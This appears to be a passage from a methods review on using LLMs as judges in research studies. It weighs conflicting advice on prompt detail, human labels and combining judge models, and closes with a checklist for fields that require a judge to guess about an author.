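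Researchers disagree about how detailed prompts should be. Vaugrante and Hagendorff recommend minimal prompts, Baumann and colleagues prefer detailed instructions with examples, and Camuffo and colleagues want a concrete example for every point on a scale. None of this advice has enough support to follow without testing it. Prompt detail explained almost none of the variation in Baumann and colleagues' analysis, and Vaugrante and Hagendorff's toxicity judges did better with longer prompts.

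Detail in the evaluator's prompt matters most when a study defines a term differently from ordinary usage, as studies of harmful requests often do. Researchers can compare the results of a brief and a detailed prompt with human labels, counting wrong passes and wrong fails separately.

Chehbouni and colleagues argue that research on judges has concentrated on "technical fixes" and neglected documentation. The two solve different problems. Documentation can show that a study never defined harm, a flaw no statistical correction can repair, but removing a known bias from the result requires a correction. Researchers who have to choose where to start should define harm before working on a correction, because the human labels used in the correction depend on that definition.

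**Human labels alone or with a judge.** Baumann and colleagues found that 1,000 human labels alone gave the most reliable conclusions on average. Camuffo and colleagues cite work showing that combining a judge with human labels can give more precise estimates than human labels alone. Human labels alone are safer if the expected difference is large enough to detect with the available sample. If it is smaller, an accurate judge with a correction may help by adding information from thousands of other texts.

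Baumann and colleagues also suggest using uncorrected model labels alongside human ones when missing a real effect would be worse than reporting a false one. This may be reasonable for finding ideas to test later, but it is hard to justify for a study's main conclusion, given a false-effect rate of at least 30%.

Baumann and colleagues recommend choosing the one model that performs best on human labels, while Vaugrante and Hagendorff recommend combining two or three. Kohli's results with a panel of nine judges suggest that the choice depends on whether the study has enough human labels to identify the best model. If it doesn't, combining several models is safer, and their disagreements show which texts people should check.

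### A checklist for speculative fields

Neither LLJ Cards nor the variance-aware protocol has specific rules for fields that require a judge to guess about an author. The checklist below combines the evidence on extra fields, stated cues and author inference. No study has tested it as a whole.

1. **Justify each field by the construct.** Write down why the definition requires the information. In the chatbot study, a user's stated purpose may help determine whether a request is harmful. The user's age doesn't, unless the definition treats requests from children differently.
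2. **Get the main verdict in a separate call.** The prompt for that call should not mention the speculative field, even to request it after the verdict. If the construct includes intent, define what counts as evidence of intent in the main prompt.
3. **Allow "cannot tell".** Report how often the judge chose this answer in each group, and don't drop those texts from the main analysis.
4. **Run the study with and without the field.** Use the same texts and model version, and repeat both prompts to measure random variation. Compare the verdicts for each group as well as overall. If the field is already in a separate call, a test on a sample is enough to show whether combining the calls would have changed the result.
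5. **Publish the full prompt and both results.** Include the order of the output fields and any prompts tried earlier. Say before running the comparison which version will provide the main result, so that nobody can choose the more convenient one afterwards.
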